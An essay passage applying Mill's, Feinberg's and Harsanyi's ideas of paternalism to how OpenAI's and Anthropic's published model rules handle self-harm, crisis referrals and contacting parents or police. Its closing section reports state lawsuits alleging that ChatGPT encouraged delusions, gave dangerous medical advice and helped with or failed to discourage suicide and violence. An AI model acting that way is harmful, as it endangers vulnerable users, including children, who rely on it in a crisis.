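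OpenAI publishes rules for its models in the *Model Spec*. Under the 2025 versions, the models should not encourage or enable self-harm. They should instead listen, encourage the person to seek support, and give details of crisis services if there may be immediate danger. ChatGPT refers people to 988 in the United States and Samaritans in the UK, both available at any hour.

Offering a phone number is hardly paternalism, and resembles Mill's bystander warning the man at the bridge. Refusing to help with self-harm is what Harsanyi called negative paternalism. The refusal applies to everyone, and for an adult whose wish is informed and settled, it is hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense. It is still a good rule for a chatbot, because mistakenly helping a person in a passing crisis could take decades from their life, while a dying patient in Oregon loses little by having to ask a doctor, who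 can meet her and ask her again on another day.

OpenAI has a different rule for when to involve other people. In August 2025 it said that it might tell the police about users who planned to hurt others, but that it wasn't reporting users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. This is close to Mill's distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself. In September 2025 it said that it would try to contact the parents of a user under 18 who was thinking about suicide, and the authorities if it couldn't reach the parents and the danger was immediate. Contacting them goes further than refusing to help, but it is soft paternalism, and Mill also made an exception for children. The company planned to treat users as under 18 when it wasn't sure of their age, so some adults will get protection meant for children.

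Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to weigh people's welfare against their autonomy when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves, and generally to lean towards autonomy. Users can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal problems, as long as there is no sign that they are at risk. This is soft paternalism, because Claude takes people at their word until there is a reason for doubt.

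The constitution also sets a minimum that protects users from operators, the businesses that build products with Claude. An operator can limit what Claude talks about, but it can't stop Claude from directing someone to emergency services or giving basic safety information when a life is at risk. Here Anthropic puts the user's interests ahead of direct alignment with the operator. The rule isn't paternalistic towards the user, because it overrides the operator's wishes and not the user's.

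Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states did so on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI answers that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

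If the allegations about suicide are true, the model violated OpenAI's own rules, and no theory of paternalism discussed here would justify helping a child in crisis to die. OpenAI's reply is most relevant to the claims about children and much less relevant to a forty-year-old whose despair began last week. His age gives the company no reason to step in, so the model has to judge from the conversation alone whether he would still want to die a month from now.
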